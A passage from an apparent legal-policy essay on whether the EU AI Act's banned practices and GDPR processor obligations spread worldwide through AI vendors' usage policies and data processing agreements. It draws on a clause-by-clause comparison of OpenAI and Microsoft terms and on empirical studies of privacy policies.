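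Someone who holds the contract view can concede that the institutions stay in Europe but argue that the ban was meant to stop employers from scoring their workers' emotions. If the call centre drops the plan, its agents get that benefit without a regulator. Europe's own regulators had also announced no action in the ban's first year. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* points out that EU companies may need information and cooperation from their suppliers to meet their own duties, so contracts can include monitoring and record-keeping as well as bans.

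The reply supports only a weaker version of the contract argument, in which a foreign operator behaves as the statute would have required for as long as the vendor insists. The agents in Cebu still have no remedy if the vendor stops insisting.

### Five cruxes

The two sides would have much less to argue about if they agreed on the answers to five questions.

1. *Are the terms uniform?* One policy for all customers, applied alike in Germany and the Philippines, would take most of the force out of Frankenreiter's objection. Regional limits, even on the Article 5 categories, would strengthen it considerably.

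2. *Does the clause keep the statute's meaning?* A policy that simply says "no social scoring" drops the Act's conditions and leaves the vendor to decide what counts. If vendors routinely widen or narrow the categories, the EU may have supplied the vocabulary while the vendors wrote the rule.

3. *Do customers pass the restrictions on?* Henderson and Lemley's argument is strongest at the end of a supply chain, where the user, like a call centre that bought its software from a firm in Manila, may have agreed to nothing.

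4. *Do users comply?* *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) argues, as its title indicates, that the means of checking are missing for AI licences. Account closures reveal only the breaches that a vendor noticed.

5. *Does a penalty on the vendor change the result?* Article 5 does not punish a vendor because a Philippine customer scores its Philippine staff, so the vendor has little legal reason to look. Legislators can supply one. California's AI Transparency Act makes the AI developers it covers require, by contract, that licensees preserve a system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. A developer that learns of a breach must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will work for open-weight models, whose makers may have no enforceable licence to revoke. If clauses change conduct mainly where the vendor faces a penalty, then vendor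 terms extend a statute only as far as the statute can threaten the vendor.

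## What AI vendors' worldwide terms take from the EU AI Act

OpenAI and Microsoft both list forbidden uses in detail and date their changes, so their terms are well suited to checking whether vendors' terms are uniform and keep the EU AI Act's meaning. The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) effective 20 November 2026 covers everyone who uses its services. Version 2.0 of Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, dated April 2025, covers every customer of its business AI services, the customers' users, and the applications they build.

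Both documents include most of the bans in Article 5, and neither limits them to Europe. The call centre in Cebu could not use either vendor's models to score its agents' emotions by voice. But both vendors changed the bans, usually by dropping the Act's limits on them.

### Article 5, clause by clause

In the table, "broader" means that the contract also forbids conduct the Act allows.

| Practice | AI Act | OpenAI, November 2026 | Microsoft, April 2025 |
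|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Bans subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm | Broader: any manipulation or deception | Mixed: any deception, but subliminal techniques only with intent to manipulate and resulting harm |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Bans exploiting age, disability or social or economic situation, with a similar harm test | Broader: no harm test | Near-verbatim |
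| Social scoring | Bans scores that lead to bad treatment in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to the conduct | Broader: any evaluation of people by behaviour, traits or biometric data | Broader: any scoring or predictive profiling that leads to unfavourable treatment |
| Crime prediction | Bans predictions made solely from profiling or personality | Near-verbatim, without the Act's exception | Near-verbatim, with the exception |
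| Face databases | Bans building them by untargeted scraping | Different test: bans them without the consent of the people in them | Near-verbatim |
| Emotion inference | Bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Near-verbatim | Broader: banned everywhere, without those exceptions |
| Biometric sorting | Bans inferring race, politics, religion and similar traits from biometric data | Broader: any sensitive attribute | Near-verbatim, plus a wider ban on inferring traits such as gender |
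| Real-time biometric identification in public | Bans it for law enforcement, with exceptions | Broader: banned for everyone, without exceptions | Different test: banned without consent, plus bans on some police uses |
| Intimate images without consent | Bans AI systems that make realistic ones of identifiable people | Broader: all such content | Broader: even if not sexually explicit |
| Child sexual abuse material | Bans AI systems that make it | Broader: AI-generated or not | Broader: even where legal |
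| High-risk uses (Annex III) | Allows them under conditions | Different in kind: no automation of high-stakes actions without human review | Different in kind: no consequential decisions without human oversight |

Microsoft's clause on exploiting vulnerabilities is the clearest case of copying. The Act protects "a natural person or a specific group of persons" and later mentions the behaviour of "that person or a person belonging to that group". Microsoft shortened the first phrase to "a person" but kept the second, so its clause refers to "that group" without having mentioned one, an error unlikely in a clause written from scratch. Microsoft's ban on face scraping also repeats a phrase from the Act, and its clause on crime prediction keeps the Act's exception for tools that help people assess a suspicion already based on verifiable facts.

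OpenAI paraphrases more, and its clause on social scoring prohibits much more than the Act does. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #24* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, explains that credit scoring typically stays lawful if it uses relevant data, follows the sector's rules and leads to proportionate treatment. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) adds the example of an online shop that gives privileges to customers who buy a lot and return little. OpenAI forbids any evaluation or classification of individuals based on their social behaviour or personal traits, including social scoring and profiling. Read literally, the clause forbids both the credit scoring and the shop's privileges, and probably a manager's use of AI to help with performance reviews. OpenAI is very unlikely to mean it literally, because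 another clause of the same policy allows high-stakes uses in credit and employment if a person reviews them. OpenAI therefore decides which evaluations the clause covers, and a customer in Manila has no equivalent of the Commission's guidelines to help predict those decisions.

A vendor can keep the Act's wording and still change its meaning. OpenAI, for example, bans inferring emotions in workplaces and educational settings, with the Act's exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The German regulator interprets the Act's ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, but OpenAI's clause has no such limit. An employer in Cebu who used the model to guess agents' moods from their typed messages would therefore probably breach the contract.

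Microsoft's ban differs from the Act in the opposite way. It covers only inferences from physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as facial movements or speech patterns, but applies in every setting, including customer service, where the Act allows such inferences. It also lacks the Act's exception that lets an airline monitor pilots for fatigue, at least if fatigue counts as an emotional state.

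The Act's ban on biometric identification applies only to law enforcement and has exceptions, such as police searches for missing people. OpenAI's ban drops both the limit and the exceptions, so it also covers a shopping centre that wants to recognise known shoplifters at the door. A police force would need OpenAI's approval, which the company grants case by case. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) go further and forbid customers to use image and video features to help identify anyone.

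Both vendors also use consent as a test, which the original eight bans in Article 5 do not. OpenAI forbids face-recognition databases "without data subject consent", and "data subject" is the GDPR's term for a person whose data someone processes. Microsoft allows continuous tracking of a person who has validly consented. So the European material in these policies comes from more than one law, and the vendors have combined it with their own rules.

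The Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, but neither OpenAI nor Microsoft includes a general exemption of that kind in its bans. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared five vendors' terms from November 2025 to see how they affect researchers. They concluded that restrictions on profiling and emotion inference could block a good deal of ordinary social science, such as studies that link people's online behaviour to their personality. They also worried that OpenAI's clause on crime prediction would block research on online warning signs of violence. That reading seems too strict, since the clause covers only predictions made "solely" from traits or profiling, but a cautious ethics board might adopt it anyway. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "research use" addendum that would restore some of what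 the Act already allows.

### High-risk uses

OpenAI's policy keeps only one of the Act's conditions for high-risk uses, human oversight. It forbids customers from automating high-stakes actions in twelve areas without human review. Under this clause, the call centre in Cebu could use a model to dismiss agents as long as a supervisor reviewed each dismissal, even if nobody had ever tested the system for bias.

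Microsoft's code is somewhat closer to the Act. It bans consequential decisions without appropriate human oversight and requires customers to test their applications continuously, provide a channel for complaints and disclose when AI made a decision. These duties resemble parts of the Act's high-risk and transparency rules, but they apply to every application a customer builds on the service. An earlier Microsoft code already contained most of them.

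OpenAI's twelve areas overlap heavily with Annex III. Both lists include critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit, insurance, essential government services, law enforcement and migration. OpenAI's "product safety components" correspond to the Act's other high-risk group, AI in products under EU safety law. OpenAI also lists housing, which is not in Annex III, and national security, although the Act does not apply to systems used only for that purpose. Housing is a familiar category in American law. Colorado's 2024 AI statute, as first enacted, covered decisions about education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.

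The terms of xAI, which makes the Grok models, help separate American from European influence. Davidson and colleagues quote its clause on high-stakes automation, which lists credit, education, employment, housing, insurance, legal and medical decisions. This list nearly matches Colorado's and omits critical infrastructure, migration and product safety, the areas that suggest EU influence. OpenAI's list probably combines American and European sources. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Donelson on the October 2025 version, links OpenAI's rules on professional advice to a revision Anthropic had announced that August and to new state laws, such as California's on AI-generated messages to patients.

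OpenAI kept its restrictions on high-risk uses when EU lawmakers postponed the Annex III duties, and it tightened them in November 2026. Its *Usage policies* (2025), dated October 2025, covered the automation of high-stakes "decisions". The November 2026 version covers "actions", including transactions and submissions that materially affect a person's rights or safety. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the change as a clarification. The Act's timetable is an unlikely cause, since the duties were postponed. The spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as giving answers, is a better explanation.

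### Dates and causes

Vendors' terms were different before the Act applied. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) catalogued 30 developers' policies in April 2024 and found 127 distinct restrictions. Harassment and disinformation each appeared in 26 policies, but only seven explicitly prohibited surveillance. Klyman also noted that the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies but does not require them to ban any particular use. Chinese guidance from February 2024, by contrast, specified 31 risks that developers must prohibit.

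OpenAI's changelog is consistent with the Act having prompted its clauses but does not prove it. On 29 January 2025, four days before Article 5 began to apply, OpenAI updated its policies "to clarify prohibitions under applicable laws". The entry does not name the Act, and its wording would also describe an ordinary compliance-with-law clause. On 29 October 2025, about nine months after Article 5 took effect, OpenAI replaced its policies with a single set for all users and products. That version bans Article 5's categories of workplace emotion inference, social scoring and crime prediction in the same terms as the current one.

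The Commission's request that providers exclude prohibited practices in their terms gave vendors a reason to write such clauses. Wilson Sonsini reports that the request covers general-purpose systems, and that a provider who learns of misuse, for example on its own platform, should take appropriate measures. Both points concern systems on the EU market, so the vendor itself chose to apply the clause in the Philippines.

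Microsoft gives more direct evidence that the Act influenced its terms. On 26 February 2025, 22 days after the Commission published the guidelines, it merged three earlier codes into one. It describes the new code as "designed to better align with emerging AI regulations" and gives the EU AI Act as its example. Microsoft's *Innovate with AI while complying with the EU AI Act* says the company has updated contracts to prevent improper use of its systems. Microsoft has also written the Act's prohibited practices into an internal policy that employees must consult before developing or deploying an AI system.

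In November 2024, Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, since merged and replaced, already banned social scoring, biometric sorting and emotion inference. Some of its phrases were the Act's own, such as "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", so Microsoft was borrowing from the legislation before Article 5 applied. The code had no clause on face scraping or on predicting crime from profiling. Its 2025 replacement has both, in language very close to the Act's, which is strong evidence that the Act led Microsoft to add these two clauses.

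Aligning with the Act also loosened some of Microsoft's restrictions. The 2024 code banned exploiting a person's vulnerabilities outright, whereas the 2025 code bans it only where it distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. The 2024 code also banned all subliminal techniques, but the 2025 code bans them only where there is intent and harm. The ban on biometric sorting gained the Act's exceptions for labelling datasets and for law enforcement. Bradford's theory is about strict rules spreading, but here customers outside the EU received the Act's exceptions as well as its prohibitions. The practical difference may be small, because the code also bans any use that can harm people.

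Other restrictions originated outside the Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not ban emotion recognition, and in June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the features of its face-analysis service that inferred emotional states. Microsoft's worldwide emotion ban therefore looks like its own policy, and the Act later gave it legal backing in workplaces and schools. The code's bans on facial recognition by US state and local police are even less likely to come from the EU.

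OpenAI and Microsoft both prohibited non-consensual intimate content and child sexual abuse material before EU lawmakers added bans on them to Article 5 in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the new bans cover systems designed to make such material and some systems that were not. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the lawmakers' explanation, which lists "usage restrictions" among the safeguards that can keep a general system lawful. Vendors that already had these clauses now have a European legal reason to keep them, so it will be hard to tell from the text of the terms why they do.

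### Vendors with thinner terms

Access to the European market is not enough to put Article 5 into a vendor's terms, because Google and xAI have that access but lack most or all of the relevant restrictions. In the comparison by Davidson and colleagues, only Anthropic and OpenAI restricted criminal justice, surveillance and law-enforcement uses as a category. Google had a single clause on tracking people without consent, and xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had nothing comparable. The comparison took its categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's headings, which may make the other vendors' terms look emptier than they are, but the gap is too wide for that to be the whole explanation.

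Anthropic's terms show the Act's influence. The company bans systems that infer the emotions "of a natural person, except for medical or safety reasons". "Natural person" is a term from European legislation, and the exceptions come from Article 5. The Act's ban covers only workplaces and education, so Anthropic's is broader. Another clause prohibits subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's decisions. It closely follows the substance of Article 5 but omits the requirement of significant harm.

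A vendor that leaves these categories out has not necessarily neglected European law. All five vendors prohibit illegal activities, which already covers Article 5 for a customer in Germany but does not extend it to a customer in Cebu. This weakens the argument that a single worldwide policy must spread the strictest rule, because a ban on illegal activities is also a single worldwide policy, takes no extra work to administer, and varies in effect with local law. Vendors can therefore have uniform terms without spreading EU rules, so OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had some further reason for naming the practices. It may have been the Commission's request for explicit exclusions, worry about output that crosses borders, or agreement with the bans.

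Mistral, the French developer whose privacy documents mention the Act, listed its use restrictions in its API terms and in a moderation policy for its chatbot when Klyman catalogued them in 2024. Because Mistral is French, its terms are not evidence that vendors outside the EU bring European law into their contracts, but its customers in the Philippines do receive a European company's terms.

### OpenAI's help pages and European terms

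OpenAI's help article *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements*, online in June 2026, describes the reach of the Act's bans in two ways. It says the company expects customers to avoid activities that are illegal under the Act "if they are located or established in the EU", which would leave the operator in Cebu free to go ahead. But it then lists the eight prohibited practices, tells readers not to use any OpenAI service for them, and refers readers to the usage policies.

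In a newer page from July 2026, *EU AI Act: OpenAI Resources and Customer Guidance*, OpenAI replaces the condition about location with "where the EU AI Act applies", which is more accurate given the Act's rule on output used in the EU. OpenAI still tells readers, without that condition, not to use its services for practices the Act prohibits. This instruction is ambiguous in the same way as the clauses citing Article 5 described earlier.

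The usage policy settles most of this for the call centre. It explicitly covers workplace emotion inference, without mentioning the Act in that clause or setting a geographic limit, while both help pages say they are not legal advice. The help pages show that OpenAI treats the Act as a law for some of its customers, although it has written much of Article 5 into its rules for all of them. They also describe narrower bans than the usage policy does. The older article sets out the Act's exceptions for police searches, but the usage policy has no such exceptions for a European police force to rely on.

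OpenAI also has separate terms for European consumers. These *Europe Terms of Use* require users to follow applicable law as well as the company's listed policies. OpenAI could have put the Article 5 list in this contract, but put it in the common policy instead. The separate terms support Frankenreiter's point that contracts are easy to divide, but the common policy shows a large vendor choosing uniform rules on use. The reason could have been the cost of working out which customers' output ends up in Europe, but not the cost of writing a second document, since OpenAI already pays to keep regional contracts.

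### Resale and other companies' models

Many businesses use these models through another company. Databricks, a US data-software firm, hosts a copy of OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy among its legal documents, including the ban on workplace emotion inference. The copy dates from 7 November 2025 and lacks the November 2026 changes. A reseller that attaches a fixed copy can leave its customers with outdated rules unless its contract also points them to the current version.

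Other firms pass on a vendor's terms by linking to them. *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2025), a one-page list for customers of the software company Optro, refers users of its Azure OpenAI features to Microsoft's code of conduct. In October 2025 the list still used the title of a code that Microsoft had replaced in February, but such a link leads to whatever text Microsoft currently publishes. Optro's customers can therefore receive a ban on face scraping that neither they nor Optro ever discussed.

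Vendors' terms also reach end users through intermediary companies. Microsoft requires customers to ensure that the applications they build comply with its code, so a Manila firm that sold an emotion-scoring product built on Microsoft's services would be in breach, whatever it had told the call centre. For voice features, Microsoft also requires customers either to tell outside users about the restrictions or to make them accept binding terms. Since November 2026, OpenAI has required intermediaries to get its prior approval before giving third parties direct access to its models. A company does not need approval merely because its application uses a model for its features, so the Manila firm would not need it, and OpenAI might never learn of the call centre.

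Microsoft has also extended its code to other companies' models. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026), a log of amendments to its product terms, records that on 1 June the company clarified which models on its Azure cloud count as "Non-Microsoft Products" and added that customers must still follow the code when using them. Customers who use another developer's model through Azure must therefore accept Microsoft's rule on emotion recognition, even if the developer's own terms have none. The same log notes that on 5 March 2026 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, moved to global generative AI terms similar to Microsoft's.

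This gives a cloud company more influence over the spread of these categories than most model developers have, because its code applies to whole catalogues of models. The influence ends when the customer leaves the platform, for example to run an open-weight model itself.

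## GDPR data processing agreements outside Europe

An AI usage policy restricts the customer, whereas a data processing agreement (DPA) mainly restricts the vendor. If a vendor gives GDPR terms to a customer in Manila, it takes on extra work, such as reporting breaches, supporting audits and deleting data when the contract ends. This work continues for as long as customers rely on the terms, so the vendor has a stronger reason to limit them to Europe than to limit a usage policy's ban on emotion scoring. It is disputed whether vendors write weaker terms for customers outside Europe or offer everyone the same terms.

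### What Article 28 requires

Under the GDPR, the customer in a data processing agreement is the controller and the supplier is the processor. If a call centre keeps its staff records with a cloud company, the call centre is the controller and the cloud company is the processor. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021) treat these roles as crucial because they determine who is responsible for complying with the law.

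Article 28 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR's official title, allows a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees. It also requires a contract in which the processor promises to:

- use the data only on the controller's documented instructions
- hold its staff to confidentiality
- keep the data secure
- help the controller respond to people who exercise their rights, for example by asking for a copy of their data
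- help the controller deal with data breaches and assess risky uses of data
- delete or return the data when the service ends
- give the controller the information it needs to demonstrate compliance, and allow audits and inspections

A processor also needs the controller's authorisation before it hires another processor. It must pass its obligations on to that subcontractor, and it stays liable to the controller if the subcontractor breaks them. The United Kingdom kept the duty to pass the obligations on after it left the EU. The duty appears in *Controller and processor*, the UK's version of this chapter of the GDPR.

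Suppose an insurer in Dublin stores customer records with a US cloud company, which pays a firm in Cebu to handle technical support. If the support staff can see the records, the cloud company must put the same data protection obligations it owes the insurer into its contract with the Cebu firm. The Cebu firm must do the same if it hands some of the work to a firm in Davao. The GDPR requires these pass-on clauses, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft decide for themselves what users of their AI models must pass on. The cloud company also has a reason to check on the Cebu firm, because it must answer to the insurer for that firm's mistakes. Vandenbergh saw little sign that retailers' environmental requirements reached second-tier suppliers, but the retailers had no comparable legal duty to pass them on.

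These duties bring GDPR rules to Cebu only because the insurer is subject to the GDPR, and they cover only the insurer's records, not the firm's files about its own employees. Testing whether vendor terms carry the GDPR beyond its legal scope requires customers who have no link to Europe and hold no Europeans' data. American vendors are a better test than European ones because, as Frankenreiter notes, the GDPR covers all handling of personal data by businesses that operate from the EU. A German vendor that gives GDPR terms to a customer in Manila may only be restating its own legal duties.

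### Standard contractual clauses and the right to sue

A company that sends personal data from the EU to a country whose privacy law the European Commission has not approved usually needs an extra safeguard. The standard contractual clauses (SCCs) are the ready-made option, and the current set is in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/914* (2021). The sender and recipient choose the module that fits their relationship and fill in an appendix describing the transfer, but they may not otherwise change the text. They can include the clauses in a wider contract and add terms that neither contradict the clauses nor harm people's fundamental rights. When the recipient is a processor, the clauses also serve as the contract that Article 28 of the GDPR requires.

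Parties may not edit the standard contractual clauses (SCCs), so a firm in Manila that signs them accepts the Commission's own wording and the law's meaning stays intact. OpenAI and Microsoft, by contrast, changed what the AI Act's prohibitions cover when they reworded them.

"Data subjects", the people whose data the sender transfers, can also enforce most of the clauses as third-party beneficiaries, even though they never signed them. If the Irish insurer sent its customers' files to the call centre in Cebu under the SCCs, a policyholder in Cork could sue the Cebu operator in an EU court for misusing her file. The operator would also have agreed to submit to the authority of an EU data protection regulator. Collecting damages in the Philippines might still be difficult.

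The SCCs show that a contract can bring in a court, a regulator and a person entitled to complain, although critics of the contract argument object that a vendor's terms carry over Europe's rules without its institutions. But the SCCs cover only the data that the insurer sends. The agents in Cebu gain no rights over the operator's own records about them, because the insurer never held those records. SCCs therefore impose European duties on companies abroad mainly for the benefit of people whose data comes from Europe.

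### Microsoft's GDPR terms

Microsoft offered the GDPR's protections to customers whom the law did not require it to cover. From 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, Microsoft extended its "GDPR Terms" to all customers of its generally available enterprise software. The terms, an attachment to the company's DPA, contain the commitments that Article 28 requires. They covered older versions for as long as Microsoft offered or supported them, although preview versions could come with weaker commitments. The terms applied to the extent that Microsoft was a processor or subprocessor of personal data, regardless of the customer's location, so they could cover a business in Cebu as well as one in Berlin.

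In 2019 the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, a large customer, negotiated changes to its contract with Microsoft. Microsoft had designed most of its enterprise services on the basis that it was only a processor, but it also used some data for its own purposes, such as managing accounts, financial reporting, fighting cyberattacks and meeting its legal obligations. Under the new terms, Microsoft accepted that it was the controller for these uses, and so directly responsible for them under the GDPR. In Microsoft's *Introducing more privacy transparency for our commercial cloud customers*, chief privacy officer Julie Brill announced that all commercial customers worldwide would get the new terms from early 2020. These terms differed substantively from the Dutch contract only where Microsoft adapted ministry-specific changes for its other customers.

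Microsoft updated its DPA again in July 2020, partly in response to the European Commission, which was also a customer, and the Commission's data protection supervisor. Microsoft gave customers longer notice before hiring a new subcontractor and let them decline new features that came with different terms. The changes again applied worldwide. Microsoft wrote in *Further Enhancing Data Protection Terms* that it had "voluntarily extended" the GDPR's core rights to its customers around the world.

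A small company in Manila could not have negotiated Microsoft's 2019 concession itself, but received it because a Dutch ministry had. This resembles the supply contracts that Vandenbergh studied, in which a powerful buyer sets terms. The GDPR gave the ministry legal grounds for complaint, and the ministry's purchasing power probably helped persuade Microsoft to act. A law may therefore spread further through vendor terms when large public bodies use it in negotiations than when vendors comply on their own.

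Bradford's theory would explain the worldwide rollout by the cost of maintaining several versions of the contract. Microsoft said it regards privacy as a fundamental right and thinks stronger protection should benefit customers everywhere. It also advertised that it was the only major cloud provider offering such terms, in Europe or beyond, which suggests it saw them as a selling point. Neither reason would force Microsoft to keep the terms outside Europe if its priorities changed. Cost may still have played a part, since one contract is easier for sales staff to explain and for lawyers to update. But Microsoft made special arrangements for one ministry, so it could probably have kept separate terms for European customers too.

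### What a customer with no European data gains

Suppose the call centre in Cebu stores its staff records in Microsoft's cloud, and all its staff are Filipino. Under the GDPR Terms, Microsoft promises to use the records only as the call centre instructs, keep them secure, report breaches, and delete or return the records when the service ends. The call centre can hold Microsoft to these promises even though nobody involved is in Europe.

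Other parts of the terms have little effect in Cebu because they depend on duties or rights that exist only under the GDPR. Microsoft agrees to help its customers respond when people exercise their GDPR rights, but the agents have no such rights against the call centre. It also agrees to help with data protection impact assessments and consulting regulators, which is useful only if local law requires something similar.

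Local law outside Europe often requires similar contracts. Nenadic and Rodriguez (2025) note in *Automated Boilerplate* that EU provisions have influenced many of the more than 100 countries with a privacy law. The rules implementing the Philippine Data Privacy Act, for example, also require a contract when one company handles personal data for another, with much the same content as Article 28. A Philippine call centre can therefore use Microsoft's terms to meet a duty under local law, so the contract adds less foreign regulation than its title suggests. Customers gain more from these terms in countries with no such law.

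The agents in Cebu gain less from the DPA than their employer does. They are not parties to the contract, which restricts Microsoft's use of their data but not the call centre's. The call centre could tell its cloud vendor to analyse their recordings for anger, and a standard DPA would give the vendor no reason to refuse. A processor has to warn its customer about instructions that break data protection law, but the GDPR does not apply to this employer, so only the vendor's usage policy could protect the agents from the call centre.

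### One document can contain two sets of rights

A vendor that wants to avoid extra costs can publish a data processing agreement (DPA) worldwide but state that it applies only where the GDPR governs the customer's data. Customers in Manila and Berlin would then accept the same document, but only the Berlin customer would benefit. A vendor can do the same with an AI usage policy by listing the AI Act's Article 5 prohibitions but limiting them to places where the Act applies.

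Privacy policies, in which companies tell the public how they use personal data, show how common such choices are. They address consumers, whereas DPAs are contracts between businesses. But they are public, and most large websites rewrote or added to them around May 2018. Frankenreiter's examples show several ways of handling Americans.

| Company | What it did in its privacy policy | Effect for users in the US |
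|---|---|---|
| Google and Facebook | Adopted essentially the same new text everywhere | Same promises as in the EU |
| Amazon | Changed its policy on its EU websites in May 2018 and left the US one alone | No change |
| WhatsApp | Described GDPR rights at length on its German site and left the US policy alone | No change |
| Pinterest | Published one text with a list of rights for users in the European Economic Area | Same text, fewer rights |
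| Airbnb | Let any user ask for erasure in April 2018, then limited full deletion to "certain jurisdictions" in January 2019 | Gained a right, then probably lost it |

Worldwide terms are not always permanent. Airbnb offered data erasure to everyone just before the GDPR took effect, then narrowed the offer nine months later. Amazon's revised EU policy suggested that the company had stopped tracking whether European customers opened its emails, so it may have changed its practices by region as well as its wording.

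Pinterest's policy said expressly that only Europeans had the rights it listed, but the text was the same on its European and American sites. A researcher who only compared the two versions could wrongly conclude that Pinterest had extended the GDPR to Americans.

### Two studies of privacy policies

Two studies of how far US companies extended GDPR protections to Americans in their privacy policies seem to disagree. *Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024) found that 75% of the companies it studied used the same privacy policy on their European and American websites. The sample had 177 firms from a range of markets, according to NYU Law's *Catching Spills*, an interview with the two researchers. A physical presence in the EU was the strongest predictor of GDPR-style protections in a firm's American policy.

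Frankenreiter collected the policies of 693 websites every week from late November 2017 to October 2019. US and other non-EU companies ran 357 of the sites for American users. In the two weeks around 25 May 2018, these 357 sites replaced or added almost 20% of their text on average, far more than at any other time in the period. From April to July, their average policy grew by 17%, to nearly 4,000 words, while European sites' policies grew by about 60%.

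A policy can get longer without giving anyone new rights, so he also had 150 of the US policies coded by hand, using their April and October 2018 versions. The coders looked for nine items that the GDPR requires. Seven were rights, such as access and erasure, and two concerned the legal basis for using data. For each item, the coders recorded whether the policy met the requirement for everyone, for nobody, or only for people in the EU. Frankenreiter could then score each policy's treatment of Americans and Europeans separately.

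In October 2018, the 150 policies scored an average of 2.98 out of nine for Europeans and 1.23 for Americans, and 58 of them treated Europeans better. Fifty-two policies included more than half of the nine requirements for European users, but only 10 did so for American users. Some protections did spread, as 44 sites had improved their terms for Americans since April, but 10 had made them worse.

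Frankenreiter's main finding is that most US services treat Europeans differently. This is true of the sites that strengthened their protections for Europeans, but not of the whole coded sample, in which 92 of the 150 policies (61%) did not favour Europeans. That share is not very far from the 75% that Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found, so the two results are closer than they first seem. Two further differences explain much of the remaining gap.

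The 75% figure counts firms with the same policy on their American and European websites. A policy like Pinterest's would count as uniform, while Frankenreiter's coders would record that it favours Europeans. NYU Law describes firms with identical wording as giving up the benefits of weaker American terms. That is true of a firm like Google, which made the same promises to everybody, but not of a firm that put a European section into a worldwide document. The 75% figure is therefore an upper limit on the share of firms that gave Americans and Europeans the same rights.

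Uniform policies can also be weak. An average of 1.23 out of Frankenreiter's nine requirements means that many sites promised Americans almost nothing, and some of those promised Europeans almost nothing too. Kevin Davis told the interviewer that even in the EU compliance was imperfect and that many US policies still did not reflect the GDPR. A better sign of its influence is Davis and Marotta-Wurgler's finding, cited by Nenadic and Rodriguez, that the GDPR had at least partly influenced more than half of the US-facing policies they inspected. The two findings are compatible because a partly influenced policy can still meet only one or two of the nine requirements.

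### Cost, reputation and European offices

The studies disagree more seriously about why some firms extend protections. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis think their results are consistent with the cost of running different standards in different parts of one firm, as Bradford's theory predicts. They also found that terms that are cheaper to comply with spread more readily. They found no support for the idea that firms feared penalties if a European happened to use the American site.

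Frankenreiter examined which of the 70 US sites that had strengthened their policies gave Americans and Europeans the same protection. If sites did this to avoid the cost of treating the two groups separately, those with many European visitors should have been more likely to do it, because they would have fewer non-Europeans to cover voluntarily. He found no significant relationship. Large sites were more likely to protect both groups equally, the opposite of what his account of cost predicts. In his model, the probability was about 24% for an online shop with 22 million visitors a month and about 40% for one with 113 million. For a dating site with 22 million, it was about 81%. Dating sites have no obvious difficulty telling Americans from Europeans, but their users have strong reasons to care about privacy, so he concluded that customer demand was a more likely explanation than cost. Large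 companies may also have hoped to persuade American regulators that no new law was necessary.

Seventy sites is a small sample, and the results depend on which characteristics the model includes. Frankenreiter's analysis accounted for visitors and type of business but not for whether a company had European offices. Large companies are more likely to have them, so offices could explain some of the apparent effect of size.

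Marotta-Wurgler and Davis suggest that offices matter because compliance staff in Europe talk to their colleagues. They can pass on their knowledge, and American lawyers may come to share their sense that the GDPR is important. Their study is better evidence for the role of compliance staff than Vandenbergh's research on managers' norms, because it compares firms that differ in exactly this respect. There is also a legal explanation, since the GDPR applies to data handled in connection with the activities of an EU office, even if the handling takes place elsewhere. The limits of that rule are unclear. Frankenreiter thinks the EU's Court of Justice is unlikely to apply it when the customer, the headquarters and the business units involved are all outside the EU, though a cautious company might prefer not to rely on that.

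Businesses that buy cloud services may get uniform terms more often than consumers do. Their lawyers read contracts, and a multinational customer may want the same DPA for all its offices. In *Contracting for Personal Data*, Davis and Marotta-Wurgler (2019) found that GDPR compliance varied across markets, which suggests that firms adjust their terms to their customers. They also found that cloud companies' privacy policies treated ordinary consumers and more sophisticated customers the same way. Both findings suggest caution in using the averages for websites, including dating sites and online shops, to predict what a cloud or AI company puts in its DPA.

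### What websites did after May 2018

Companies can change their promises more easily than their practices. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) measured practice directly by counting the outside services that 110,706 websites contacted when their pages loaded. These services include advertising networks, analytics tools and video players, and many place cookies that can recognise a visitor later. The researchers scanned the sites about every two weeks from May 2017 to November 2018.

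The study is relevant to DPAs because a website subject to the GDPR must ensure that its suppliers handle visitors' data lawfully, and it may share responsibility when they do not. It can reduce that burden by using fewer suppliers. Peukert and colleagues sorted the websites by operator location and whether they had a European audience, then estimated the immediate change when the GDPR took effect.

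| Website's operator | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside services contacted | Change in outside services that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | In the EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The websites in the last row, 62% of the sample, had no legal duty to change, yet they reduced their contacts with outside services. Their reduction was a bit less than a third as large as that of the websites in the first row. Peukert and colleagues regard this as a sign of a Brussels Effect.

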